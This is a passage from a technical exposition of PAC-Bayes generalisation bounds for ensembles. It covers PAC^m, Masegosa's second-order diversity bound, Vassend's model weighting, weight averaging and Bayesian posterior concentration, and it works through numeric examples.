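L(ρ) ≤ L_m(ρ) ≤ L_{m−1}(ρ) ≤ … ≤ L_1(ρ) = E_ρ[L(θ)].

To see why, leave out each of the m draws in turn and average the remaining m − 1. The mean of these m averages is the average of the whole group. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the whole group is at most the mean loss of the smaller groups. Since the draws are independent and identically distributed, each smaller group has expected loss L_{m−1}(ρ).

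In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, two draws pick the same member half the time, so the expected loss is 0.378, which closes half of the Jensen gap. Four draws give 0.367 and sixteen give 0.359. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of draws. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) calls this remainder the finite-particle bias and bounds it in terms of how far the ratio of the m-draw average to the full mixture is from one.

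Here m is the number of draws, not the number of ensemble members. Five draws from an equally weighted ensemble of five contain only 3.4 different members on average, so even the loss at m = 5 is not the loss of the actual ensemble.

The proof of the PAC^m bound treats a group of m members as a single predictor and repeats the steps of the first-order proof. The prior over groups consists of m independent draws from π, and the posterior of m independent draws from ρ, so the KL divergence between them is m times KL(ρ‖π). Let L̂_m(ρ) be the m-draw loss on the n examples. If one fixes π, m and λ in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

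L(ρ) ≤ L̂_m(ρ) + ( m·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ψ_m ) / λ.

The moment term ψ_m differs from ψ only in that it measures how far the empirical loss of a group drawn from the prior can fall below its population loss. Morningstar and colleagues set λ = βmn for a constant β, which cancels the factor m and turns the KL term into KL(ρ‖π)/(βn).

### A one-line change to the code

Variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian posterior, draws m sets of weights from ρ at each training step and computes the log-probability that each one gives to each label. It then averages these log-probabilities over draws and examples, and adds the KL penalty. PAC^m instead exponentiates the log-probabilities, averages them over the draws and takes the logarithm before averaging over examples. This replaces one function call in the code and leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

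The change affects which draws learn from which examples. With the standard loss, every draw has the same weight in an example's gradient, whereas with PAC^m, a draw's weight is the probability it gives the true label divided by the sum of those probabilities across the group. Two draws with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have weights of 0.64 and 0.36, but if the second probability is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. A draw that handles an example badly is hardly corrected if another draw handles it well, so different draws can specialise.

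Training an ordinary deep ensemble does not have this effect, because each network minimises its own loss. Morningstar and colleagues warn that minimising the empirical loss of the whole mixture with no KL penalty can make flexible models overfit severely. Later papers also address the position of the logarithm. *Predictive variational inference* (2024) optimises the log score of the full mixture directly, and *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) aims to learn the best predictive distribution instead of the best parameter.

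Morningstar and colleagues saw large gains on small regression problems they had deliberately misspecified. They also trained networks to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half on three datasets, using a model that wrongly treats pixels as independent. The test log-likelihood improved quickly as m increased, but levelled off or got worse once m approached the number of images in a training batch. With the standard loss, m made little difference. On image classification, where they expected little misspecification, all the methods reached similar accuracy, and PAC^m had a somewhat better log loss for a given KL divergence.

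### The price of more draws

The inequality that shows the bound tightening with m leaves out the moment term. It compares only L̂_m(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/(βn), the part that one can compute and minimise. Morningstar and colleagues limit the moment term by assuming that each member's log loss is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter s², and obtain

ψ_m/λ ≤ βms²/2 + (1 + 1/(βm)) ln m.

This limit grows with m and does not depend on n, so more data does not reduce it. Choosing β in proportion to 1/m slows the growth to the order of ln m but makes the KL penalty m times larger. With β = 1/m, the KL term is m·KL(ρ‖π)/n.

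They suggest that a bounded likelihood might give a better result, and capping the loss does help. If no member's loss can exceed C, the same is true of an average of m members, so Hoeffding's lemma gives ψ_m ≤ λ²C²/(8n), the same bound as for one member. With the best λ, and ignoring the small confidence term, the total penalty is C√( m·KL(ρ‖π)/(2n) ), which goes to zero as n grows but increases with the square root of m.

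The table compares these penalties with the m-draw loss from the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The sub-Gaussian column uses s = β = 1. The capped column uses 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 1,000 and C = ln 1,000, as in the previous section's capping example.

| Draws m | m-draw loss | Sub-Gaussian limit on ψ_m/λ | Total penalty, capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
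| 2 | 0.378 | 2.04 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 3.73 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 0.359 | 10.95 | 2.76 |

In the capped case, going from one draw to two adds 0.29 nats to the penalty, so the guarantee improves only if averaging two draws lowers the loss on the n examples by more than that. This can't happen if the members already fit those examples almost perfectly, because their average loss there is close to zero.

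PAC^m is therefore more convincing as a training objective than as a guarantee. One can ignore the moment term when optimising ρ for a fixed m, but not when comparing values of m. Morningstar and colleagues recommend choosing β by cross-validation for each m and n, but their theorem requires β to be fixed beforehand, so a guarantee for the chosen β would need a grid, as for λ. They also suggest that the growth of the moment term might explain the levelling-off in the image experiments, but noisy gradients could also explain it.

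### Weighting models that are already trained

The same problem arises when someone has K finished models of different kinds and wants to choose weights for averaging their predictions. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, remarks that standard PAC-Bayes bounds have the logarithm in the "wrong" place for this purpose. His method chooses the weights ρ that minimise

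KL(ρ‖π_op) + n·L̂(ρ),

where L̂(ρ) is the ensemble's loss on the training data. The weights π_op penalise overfitting. A model's optimism, op, is its total log loss on n new examples minus its total log loss on the n training examples, and π_op is proportional to e^(−op). In practice one has to estimate the optimism, and Vassend uses five-fold cross-validation. Although he calls π_op a prior, it depends on the data, so it is not a prior in the PAC-Bayes sense.

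He gives two bounds to support the method. The first assumes that none of the n examples had a role in fitting the models. With any fixed prior π, it reads

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) )/n + s²/2 + √( 2v ln(1/δ)/n ).

This bound does account for the benefit of averaging, because its empirical term is the ensemble's own loss. The proof assumes that each model's log loss is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter s², and starts from the first-order bound at λ = n, which gives the constant s²/2. Here Vassend relies on a corollary by Germain and colleagues. Morningstar and colleagues had found a mistake in the corollary's original proof, but showed that the result holds under Vassend's assumption.

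The proof then requires the Jensen gap on the sample to be close to its expected value for all weights at once, and v describes how much the gap fluctuates. Vassend assumes that the largest gap over all choices of weights is sub-Gaussian. This isn't quite enough, since the largest gap could be stable while the gaps for particular weights fluctuate, so it is safer to assume uniform closeness directly. The proof also combines two statements that each fail with probability up to δ, so the right-hand side should have δ/2 in place of δ.

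With ten models, a uniform prior and all the weight on one model, the penalty in the formula as printed is 0.58 nats when n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and s² = v = 1. The constant s²/2 accounts for 0.50 of this but does not affect which weights are best. If the models hardly overfit, one can replace the loss on fresh examples with the training loss, and minimising the bound then amounts to Vassend's method with a freely chosen prior.

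The second bound is for models that overfit. Let r be the smallest ratio, over the K models, of a model's total loss on new data to its total loss on the training data. The bound requires r > 1 and positive training losses. Rearranged, with π uniform over the models, it is

L(ρ) ≤ ( (r/(r − 1)) E_ρ[op] + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ψ )/n.

By the definition of r, a model's loss on new data is at most r/(r − 1) times its optimism, and substituting this into the first-order bound gives the result. The substitution is exact if every model has the same ratio. At r = 1.1 the factor is 11, so the bound can be very loose if even one model barely overfits. The bound still contains ψ at λ = n, which is unknown and possibly infinite, although Vassend describes the bound as free of assumptions about tails. He applies Jensen's inequality at the first step, so the bound does not reflect any gain from averaging.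 It mainly helps to explain why penalising optimism works well on small samples.

Vassend's experiments test fairly directly whether the average over models should go inside or outside the logarithm. His method puts it inside, while a common alternative, negative exponentiated weighting, minimises the same objective with the average outside. He averaged six kinds of model, including random forests and logistic regression, on twelve datasets. The mean log loss was 0.337 with the average inside and 0.344 with it outside. The gap was small on the smallest dataset, with 65 observations (0.270 against 0.272), and larger on the largest, with 30,161 (0.326 against 0.345), as one would expect if the alternative concentrates on a single model as data accumulate. Stacking, which picks the weights that give the lowest cross-validated ensemble loss, did better than both on the largest dataset, at 0.321,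 but its mean of 0.341 was slightly worse than the mean with the average inside.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Another way to use a distribution over networks is to average their weights, which gives a single network θ̄ = E_ρ[θ]. This costs no more to run than one member, and "derandomisation" results provide guarantees for it. The recent theorem by Lemire Paquin and colleagues starts from the first-order bound and adds and subtracts the losses of θ̄:

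L(θ̄) ≤ L̂(θ̄) + Ω + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ψ )/λ,

where Ω = ( L(θ̄) − E_ρ[L(θ)] ) − ( L̂(θ̄) − E_ρ[L̂(θ)] ).

The first bracket is the difference in loss on new data between θ̄ and a random member, and the second is the same difference on the sample. Their bound on Ω holds for every θ̄ within a fixed distance of the origin, with ρ a normal distribution of fixed width around θ̄. It mainly assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the network's outputs and that those outputs are bounded. The penalty falls as 1/√n and depends on the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so it is smaller where the network is less sensitive to changes in its weights.

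They also call the difference between the loss at θ̄ and the average member loss a Jensen gap, but this gap differs from the one above because it involves an average over weights and can have either sign. For example, two linear classifiers might give the correct one of two labels scores of 0 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.982. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.741 and a loss of 0.300. Averaging the weights gives a score of 2, a probability of 0.881 and a loss of 0.127. If the other label is correct, the loss is 1.351 for the ensemble and 2.127 for the weight-averaged classifier. A bound on L(θ̄) therefore does not limit L(ρ), or vice versa.

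For separately trained neural networks, averaging the weights can give very different predictions from averaging the outputs. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, which outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), or |x|. Swapping the hidden units gives a second network with different weights and the same output. Averaging their predictions gives |x| again, but averaging their weights sets both input weights to zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every x. The networks in a deep ensemble start from different random weights, and nothing in their training aligns their hidden units. The theorem also assumes that ρ is a single normal distribution around θ̄, whereas an ensemble's ρ is spread over several distant points. The first-order bound, combined with Jensen's inequality, still applies to the ensemble.

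Even for a single network, the guarantee is so far theoretical. Lemire Paquin and colleagues computed their bound on the error rate for networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. At the true sample size, both their bound and the older margin-based bound they compared it with were 1. To see how the bounds vary with batch size and network width, they had to calculate them as if the sample contained between 6 billion and 100 billion images. They also replaced some worst-case quantities in the formula with the largest values seen during training, which makes the figures optimistic.

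## The second-order bound and its diversity term

First-order bounds are loose for an ensemble because they leave out the Jensen gap. PAC^m recovers part of the gap by averaging several draws inside the logarithm. Masegosa instead averages the members' log losses and subtracts a diversity term that never exceeds the gap. This term is a variance of the members' predictions, so it is zero when all members agree and grows as they disagree more.

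### A lower limit on the Jensen gap

For one example (x, y), let p be the probability that a member gives to the true label, and let p̄ be the ensemble's probability, the ρ-weighted mean of p. Taylor's theorem, applied to the logarithm around p̄, gives

ln p = ln p̄ + (p − p̄)/p̄ − (p − p̄)²/(2g²),

where g is some number between p and p̄. Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because p − p̄ averages to zero. What remains is an exact formula:

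Jensen gap = E_ρ[ (p − p̄)²/(2g²) ].

The number g is unknown and differs from member to member, but it cannot exceed p_max, the largest probability that any member of the model class gives to this label for this input. Replacing g with p_max can only make the right-hand side smaller. Averaging over new examples then gives Masegosa's Theorem 2:

L(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L(θ)] − D(ρ), where D(ρ) = E[ Var_ρ(p(y | x, θ)) / (2 p_max(x, y)²) ].

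In the running example, two members with equal weight give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their variance is 0.04, so if p_max is 0.9, the diversity term is 0.04/1.62 = 0.025 nats, a little over half of the Jensen gap of 0.043. The first-order bound wrongly ranks this pair behind two identical members that each give the label 0.68. Subtracting the diversity term corrects the ranking, with 0.375 for the mixed pair and 0.386 for the identical one.

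Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, trace the plain version to a 2012 economics working paper by Becker and improve on it. They solve Taylor's formula for the unknown factor 1/(2g²), which gives

h(p, p̄) = (ln p̄ − ln p)/(p − p̄)² + 1/( p̄(p − p̄) ).

For the logarithm, h falls as p rises, so multiplying the variance by h at the largest p gives a lower limit on the gap, and using h at the smallest p gives an upper limit. In the example the limits are 0.034 and 0.051. Liao and Berg's test used 100 random numbers between 10 and 100. The logarithm of the ratio between the numbers' arithmetic and geometric means is 0.143. The sharpened version recovers about half of this and the plain one about a quarter.

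### The maximum over the whole class

These figures take p_max over the two members, but the PAC-Bayes theorem below needs a maximum that does not depend on ρ, so it must be taken over every predictor to which the prior gives weight. For almost any label, some setting of a neural network's weights gives that label a probability close to 1, so Masegosa sets p_max to 1 for classification. The table shows how much of the gap remains for three sets of equally weighted members.

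| Probabilities for the true label | Jensen gap | Plain, members' maximum | Plain, maximum 1 | Sharpened, members' maximum | Sharpened, maximum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| 0.09, 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 four times, 0.001 once | 1.138 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.100 |

The first two rows have the same Jensen gap, but with p_max fixed at 1, the diversity term depends on the absolute size of the probabilities and almost disappears when all the members give the true label a low probability.

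The last row shows a more basic limit. The plain diversity term can never exceed 1/8 of a nat, because the members' probabilities lie between 0 and p_max and their variance is therefore at most p_max²/4. The Jensen gap has no such limit. For the 16 vision transformers that Sommer and colleagues trained, subtracting the largest possible diversity term would lower the upper bound on the ensemble loss only from 1.61 to 1.49, while the actual loss is 0.905. A similar argument shows that the sharpened term is always below 1 nat.

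The loss of accuracy is smaller when the members are closer together. In *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021) computed the sharpened bound on test data for networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found it fairly tight.

*Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap* (Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski, 2025) also avoids the maximum, by carrying the Taylor expansion further. Its next lower bound on the gap is Var_ρ(p)/(2p̄²) − μ₃/(3p̄³), where μ₃ is the third central moment of p. This recovers 0.041 of the 0.043 in the first row, but only 0.187 of the 1.138 in the last. If one member gives the true label 0.9 and four give it 0.1, the bound is −0.175, which is worse than the zero guaranteed by the ordinary Jensen inequality.

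### How the term changes the best weights

For the two forecasters who always give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, where it rains on 60% of mornings, minimising the average member loss put all the weight on the second, with a loss of 0.865. Subtracting the diversity term, with p_max taken over the two forecasters, moves the minimum to a weight of 0.29 on the first. The ensemble then forecasts 0.47 and has a loss of 0.706. With p_max set to 1, the weight is 0.17 and the loss 0.753. Both choices of p_max close more than half the gap between 0.865 and the 0.673 that equal weights achieve.

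Masegosa proves that the ensemble whose weights minimise E_ρ[L(θ)] − D(ρ) is never worse than the best single member. With all the weight on that member, the diversity term D(ρ) is zero and the bound equals the member's own loss. The minimum of the bound is therefore no higher than that loss, and the ensemble's loss is at most the bound. Masegosa leaves open the question of when the ensemble is strictly better.

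Ortega and colleagues show that, for any given weights, the ensemble beats a single model θ* if the diversity term D(ρ) is greater than E_ρ[L(θ)] − L(θ*). With equal weights, the forecasters' average loss exceeds the better forecaster's by 0.060. The diversity term is 0.070 with the forecasters' own maximum, which is enough to prove that averaging helps. With the maximum set to 1, it is only 0.045, and the condition fails even though the ensemble is much better.

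### From single members to pairs

So far the inequality involves population quantities. A usable guarantee must be in terms of the average empirical loss and D̂(ρ), the same variance term computed on the n examples. Subtracting D̂(ρ) from the first-order bound would not be valid, because the members may disagree more on the sample than on new data.

Masegosa solves this by writing the variance as an average over pairs of members. If θ' is a second, independent draw from ρ and p' is its probability for the true label, then Var_ρ(p) = E[p²] − E[p p']. Hence

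E_ρ[L(θ)] − D(ρ) = E[ L(θ, θ') ],

where the expectation is over both draws and L(θ, θ') is the population mean of the pair loss

−ln p − (p² − p p')/(2 p_max²).

The running example has four equally likely pairs. If both draws give the same member, the pair's loss is that member's own loss, 0.105 or 0.693. The pair with p = 0.9 and p' = 0.5 has a loss of −0.117, and the reverse order has a loss of 0.817. The four losses average 0.375, which is the average member loss of 0.399 minus 0.025.

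The first-order theorem now applies to pairs of members in place of single predictors. Its proof requires a loss function that is fixed before anyone sees the data, so p_max cannot depend on which members ρ selects. If the prior covers only ten finished models trained on other data, p_max can be the maximum over those ten.

This step fails for the sharpened term because the factor h(p_max, p̄) contains the ensemble's probability p̄, which changes with ρ, so the product of h and the variance is not an average over pairs. Masegosa leaves a PAC-Bayes theorem for the sharpened term as an open problem. The limit of Mazur and colleagues has the same difficulty, since p̄ appears in its denominators.

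### Charging the KL term twice and halving it

As in PAC^m with two draws, a pair of independent members costs 2·KL(ρ‖π). The first-order theorem, applied to the pair loss, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

L(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ)] − D̂(ρ) + ( 2·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ψ' )/λ.

Here ψ' is the moment term for pairs, ψ' = ln E_{π×π} E_S exp( λ(L(θ, θ') − L̂(θ, θ')) ), and L̂(θ, θ') is the mean pair loss on the sample. Masegosa's Theorem 3 sets λ = 2cn, where c is a constant chosen beforehand, and the bound becomes

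L(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ)] − D̂(ρ) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ½ ln(1/δ) + ½ψ' )/(cn).

The KL term now looks the same as in the first-order bound with λ = cn, but only because λ has been doubled, which also makes the moment term larger. If the pair loss on each example were normally distributed with variance s², ψ' would contribute cs², whereas a single member's loss with the same variance would contribute cs²/2. At c = 1 and s² = 1, the moment penalty would rise from 0.5 to 1 nat.

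Capping the loss makes the two bounds comparable, because Hoeffding's lemma then limits the moment term in each. In the earlier setting of 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 1,000 and probabilities of at least 0.001, the penalty at the best λ is 0.69 nats for the first-order bound and about 1.05 for the second-order one. The second-order penalty is larger because the KL term doubles and the pair loss has a slightly wider range. The diversity term can offset at most 0.125 of the extra 0.35 nats. With this form of the bound, the second-order guarantee could be lower only if the KL divergence were below about 125.

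### The terms that cannot be computed

Without a cap, ψ' is as unknown as ψ in the first-order bound, because the pair loss still contains −ln p and the diversity term is too small to offset it. The second-order bound therefore cannot serve as a certificate, but it can still serve as a training objective, because the average loss, the diversity term with p_max = 1 and the KL divergence are all computable.

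One cannot choose c by minimising the computable part, because ψ' changes with c. Masegosa fixes c at 1, the value at which the Bayesian posterior minimises the first-order bound, and suggests a validation set for those who want to tune it. Hauptvogel and Igel call the objective's empirical results on deep networks unsatisfactory.

### A prior on finite-precision weights

A deep ensemble consists of exact points, and its KL divergence from a continuous prior is infinite. Masegosa's Theorem 4 uses the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. If each weight takes F bits, the number of possible networks is huge but finite. A prior π_F can then give every one of them a positive probability, and for E networks with equal weight,

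KL(ρ‖π_F) = (1/E) Σ_j ln( 1/π_F(θ_j) ) − ln E.

The ensemble's KL term is the average of its members' KL terms minus ln E, so five networks have about the same KL term as one. For a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each and a uniform prior over all weight settings, each member's KL term is 32,000 · ln 2 = 22,181 nats, and the reduction for five members is ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats. The construction makes the KL term finite, but the number of weights still determines its size, which is a main reason why such bounds are loose for deep networks.

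To train by gradient descent, Masegosa replaces ln π_F(θ) with the logarithm of an ordinary normal density. On an evenly spaced grid, the two differ by a constant, the logarithm of the volume of one grid cell, which does not affect the best weights. The constant would matter a great deal in a certificate, because it can be the largest part of the KL term. Ortega and colleagues describe a continuous alternative that places a narrow normal distribution around each member. Its KL divergence grows without limit as the width shrinks to zero.

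### Training the members together

With c = 1, the objective for an ensemble of E networks is

(1/E) Σ_j L̂(θ_j) − D̂(ρ) − (1/(nE)) Σ_j ln π(θ_j).

Without D̂(ρ), the objective splits into E separate problems with the same solution, so E copies of one network would minimise it. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble differ only because their training is random. The diversity term links the members, so they have to be trained together.

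The diversity term changes how strongly training pushes up each member's probability p for the true label. If two members give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their mean p̄ is 0.7. The members' own losses push these probabilities up with strengths proportional to 1/p, or 1.11 and 2.00, while the ensemble's log loss would push both with a strength of 1/p̄, or 1.43. With p_max = 1, the second-order objective gives 1/p + (p − p̄), or 1.31 and 1.80, each between the values from the other two losses. Compared with training on its own loss, a member therefore gets less pressure on examples that the others handle better and more on those where it is ahead.

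On a single example, lowering the probability p that a member gives the true label never improves the objective, even when it increases diversity, because 1/p + p is at least 2 and the ensemble's mean probability p̄ is at most 1.

### One form for three kinds of loss

Ortega and colleagues show that similar inequalities hold for three common kinds of ensemble:

L(ρ) ≤ α( E_ρ[L(θ)] − D(ρ) ), where D(ρ) = E[ Var_ρ( f(x, y; θ) ) ].

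The function f and the constant α depend on the loss and on how the ensemble combines its members.

| Loss | Combination | Function f | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Average of numerical predictions | The member's prediction | 1 |
| Log loss | Average of probabilities | p(y given x, θ) / (√2 · p_max) | 1 |
| Errors (0 or 1) | Weighted vote | 1 if the member is wrong, otherwise 0 | 4 |

For squared loss, the loss of the average prediction exactly equals the members' mean loss minus the variance of their predictions, as Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994. Suppose two members predict temperatures of 20 and 24 degrees and the true value is 21. Their squared losses are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, and the variance of their predictions is 4. The average prediction is 22, and its loss is 5 − 4 = 1. Masegosa derived the corresponding bound for log-loss. For weighted votes, the factor of 4 in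 the bound comes from applying a second-order version of Markov's inequality to the fraction of the voting weight on members that are wrong.

All three diversity terms are averages over pairs of models, so the same PAC-Bayes argument covers them. The bound is α · [average empirical loss − D̂(ρ) + (2·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ψ')/λ], with ψ' computed for the relevant pair loss. For log loss and squared loss, ψ' again has no general upper bound. The pair loss for votes lies between 0 and 1, which makes a certificate possible.

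Ortega and colleagues then split the diversity term into two parts:

D(ρ) = Var(f) − E[ Cov( f(x, y; θ), f(x, y; θ') ) ].

The variance is over both examples and members, and the covariance measures how much two members drawn from ρ tend to do well on the same examples. Suppose one of two equally weighted members gives the true labels on two mornings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.9. Ignoring the scaling of f, the overall variance is 0.04. The covariance is 0.04 when the two draws pick the same member and −0.04 when they pick different ones, so it averages zero, leaving a diversity of 0.04. If both members gave 0.9 and then 0.5, the overall variance would still be 0.04, but the covariance would also be 0.04 for every pair of draws, and the diversity would be zero.

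The diversity term also falls as the members' losses fall. Ortega and colleagues show that D(ρ) is never greater than the average member loss, and the same holds on the training sample. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly therefore have almost no measurable diversity on that data, which limits how much the objective can help them.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe an exact decomposition of log loss by Wood and colleagues (2023), in which the diversity term is the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to each member's. It applies when the members' probabilities are combined by taking their geometric mean and rescaling it to sum to one, rather than by averaging. If two members give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this rule forecasts 0.75 and averaging forecasts 0.7. The geometric rule's log loss is 0.112 nats below the members' average whether or not it rains.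 With averaging, the reduction is 0.043 nats if it rains and 0.294 if it doesn't. Gillis and Trappenberg add that more diversity is certain to help only if the members' bias and variance stay the same, and methods that increase diversity often change both.

### A variance of losses

The diversity term above measures the spread of the members' probabilities. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2021), in *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality*, instead use the spread of the members' log losses. They wanted to explain particle methods, which train several networks at once and add a force that pushes them apart. They also found that, in regression, Masegosa's objective spread the networks so widely that the individual networks fit the data less well.

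Let G be the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for the true label, so that −ln G is their average loss. The repulsion term is

R = E_ρ[ p · G · (ln p − ln G)² ] / (4 p_max²),

and Futami and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the Jensen gap. Their proof expands the logarithm around G, where Masegosa's expands it around p̄. In the running example R is 0.013, half of the plain diversity term. For the four members at 0.9 and the one at 0.001 it is 0.095, somewhat more than the plain term's 0.080, so neither limit is always better.

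Turning this into a PAC-Bayes bound takes three independent draws from ρ. One is the member, and the other two are needed because the squared distance from the mean loss contains the square of that mean. This triples the KL term, and setting λ = 3cn cancels the factor of three. The moment term is now defined over triples, and it is as unknown as ψ'.

The factor G depends on ρ, so the theorem replaces it with the smallest probability that any member of the class gives to the label. For neural networks this probability is close to zero, so the repulsion term in the bound almost vanishes. In the running example, the term is about 0.00002 nats when the smallest probability is 0.001 and p_max = 1. Futami and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can be too pessimistic and propose a limit based on the median of the members' probabilities, which holds if the members' squared log loss has a finite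 mean. But the median also changes with ρ, so using it would break the proof's requirement that the loss over triples be fixed in advance.

The inequality is more useful for explaining existing algorithms. For an equally weighted ensemble, the variance of the losses is a sum of squared differences between pairs of members, so lowering the bound means pushing each pair's losses apart. Futami and colleagues weaken the inequality in different ways to recover the repulsive forces of two particle methods and a regulariser based on determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. The forces they derive act on the losses, while those in the original methods act on the weights or the outputs. They could not find a similar derivation for Stein variational gradient descent, a widely used particle method.

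## Posterior spread and the limits of Bayesian averaging

The diversity term is positive only if ρ puts weight on members that predict differently. Posterior spread is how widely ρ distributes its weight over different members. If each member has a single real parameter θ and ρ is a normal distribution N(m, s²), the spread is s.

Posterior spread affects three terms in the second-order bound. It changes the KL term, raises the diversity term, and usually raises the average member loss, because members far from the best one tend to predict worse. All three are easy to calculate in a one-parameter example. Member θ predicts that an outcome y, such as the morning's temperature relative to the seasonal average, is normal with mean θ and variance 1. The real outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 4, so every member's forecast is too narrow. The prior is N(0, 1).

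For a posterior N(m, s²), the KL term is

KL(ρ‖π) = ½( s² + m² − 1 − ln s² ).

With m = 0, this is zero when s = 1, the prior's width. A wider posterior increases it through the s² term, and a narrower one through the logarithm. Once s is small, each tenfold narrowing adds about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per parameter, which makes a large total in a network with millions of weights.

The average member loss is ½ ln(2π) + ½(4 + s²), which is s²/2 more than at s = 0. The ensemble's forecast is normal with variance 1 + s², and it matches the true distribution when s² = 3. Since y is continuous, p is a density, and p_max is 0.399, the peak of the normal curve. The table shows each quantity in nats for m = 0.

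| Spread s | KL term | Average member loss | Diversity term | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.808 | 2.924 | 0.001 | 2.904 |
| 0.5 | 0.318 | 3.044 | 0.015 | 2.630 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.419 | 0.039 | 2.265 |
| 1.73 | 0.451 | 4.419 | 0.057 | 2.112 |
| 3 | 2.901 | 7.419 | 0.059 | 2.270 |

The best ensemble, at s = 1.73, has almost the worst average member loss in the table. Its Jensen gap is 2.307 nats, and the diversity term captures 0.057 nats of that gap.

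In this model, spreading the posterior always raises the average member loss by more than the diversity term can offset. The ratio p/p_max equals exp(−(y − θ)²/2), which changes by at most 0.607 per unit of θ. Its variance is therefore at most 0.37s², and the diversity term is at most 0.18s², while the average member loss rises by 0.5s². With the class-wide p_max that its theorem requires, the second-order bound therefore favours almost no spread once n is large, however wrong the assumed variance is. The same bound did favour mixing the two rain forecasters, so whether it favours spread depends on the model class.

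### The argument against the Bayesian posterior

Masegosa argues that the Bayesian posterior is not the best ρ for prediction. His argument starts from a result by Germain and colleagues, who showed that the Bayesian posterior minimises the first-order bound at λ = n. For log loss, e^(−nL̂(θ)) is the probability that member θ gives to all n labels together. Let Z be the prior-weighted mean of this probability, which Bayesian statisticians call the marginal likelihood, and let ρ_B be the Bayesian posterior. Then for every ρ,

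n·E_ρ[L̂(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖ρ_B) − ln Z.

The left-hand side is n times the part of the bound that depends on ρ. The right-hand side reaches its minimum, −ln Z, at ρ = ρ_B. If the moment terms are equal, a class with a higher marginal likelihood therefore has a lower bound. Germain and colleagues offer this to explain why Bayesian model comparison penalises needless complexity.

This step is an identity and needs no assumption about the data. But it establishes rather little, because the bound applies to the average loss of the individual members.

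E_ρ[L̂(θ)] is linear in ρ, so only the KL term favours mixing. Its penalty for concentrating on one member does not grow with n, while the total loss that a better member saves does. With equal prior weights, the ensemble of the two rain forecasters starts at its best expected loss, 0.673. After ten mornings, six of them rainy, the Bayesian posterior has moved enough weight to the second forecaster to raise the loss to 0.725. At the same frequency of rain, the loss is 0.802 after 20 mornings and 0.863 after 50. The ensemble gets worse with more data because the posterior concentrates on the better single forecaster.

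For continuous parameters, Masegosa relies on a theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), which extends the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to misspecified models. As the data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameter, with a variance that shrinks like 1/n. Hauptvogel and Igel list conditions for this kind of result, including that different parameters give different predictors. Neural networks violate this condition, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. Wang and Yang allow a set of best-fitting parameters, which in their setting all represent the same predictor. A posterior can then stay widely spread over the weights while its members' predictions converge and lose their diversity.

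The posterior can also concentrate on one member when several that predict differently are equally good. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, and one forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0.9 while another always gives it 0.1. They are equally good, and averaging them with equal weights gives the true probability, 0.5. But each morning multiplies the posterior odds by nine in favour of one or the other. Over 100 mornings, the numbers of rainy and dry ones typically differ by about ten, so if the prior weights are equal, the posterior odds reach 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. The numbers are equal in only about 8% of samples, and in the rest one forecaster gets at least 81 times the weight of the other.

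A mixture can beat every member when the model is misspecified. Masegosa proves that minimising the average member loss gives the lowest ensemble loss if and only if no mixture beats the best member. Misspecification alone does not guarantee that one does. If the two forecasters gave rain 0.3 and 0.5 and the true frequency were 0.6, both would be wrong, yet every mixture would be worse than the second forecaster alone. If the temperatures in the first example had a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, any spread would widen forecasts that are already too wide. The Bayesian posterior's concentration is therefore harmful only when some mixture beats the best member.

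### Whether a large network is nearly correct

Hauptvogel and Igel consider the reply that an overparameterised network class may contain a nearly correct model, in which case concentrating on that model would do little harm. No forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities, so a mixture can improve on the best member θ* by at most the KL divergence from the truth to θ*'s predictions, averaged over inputs. If that average is 0.01 nats, no mixture can gain more than 0.01 nats over θ*.

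The reply is stronger for classification than for regression. A flexible classifier can in principle output any probabilities for any input, but a regression network that predicts a mean with a fixed noise level cannot widen its predictive distribution, however many weights it has.

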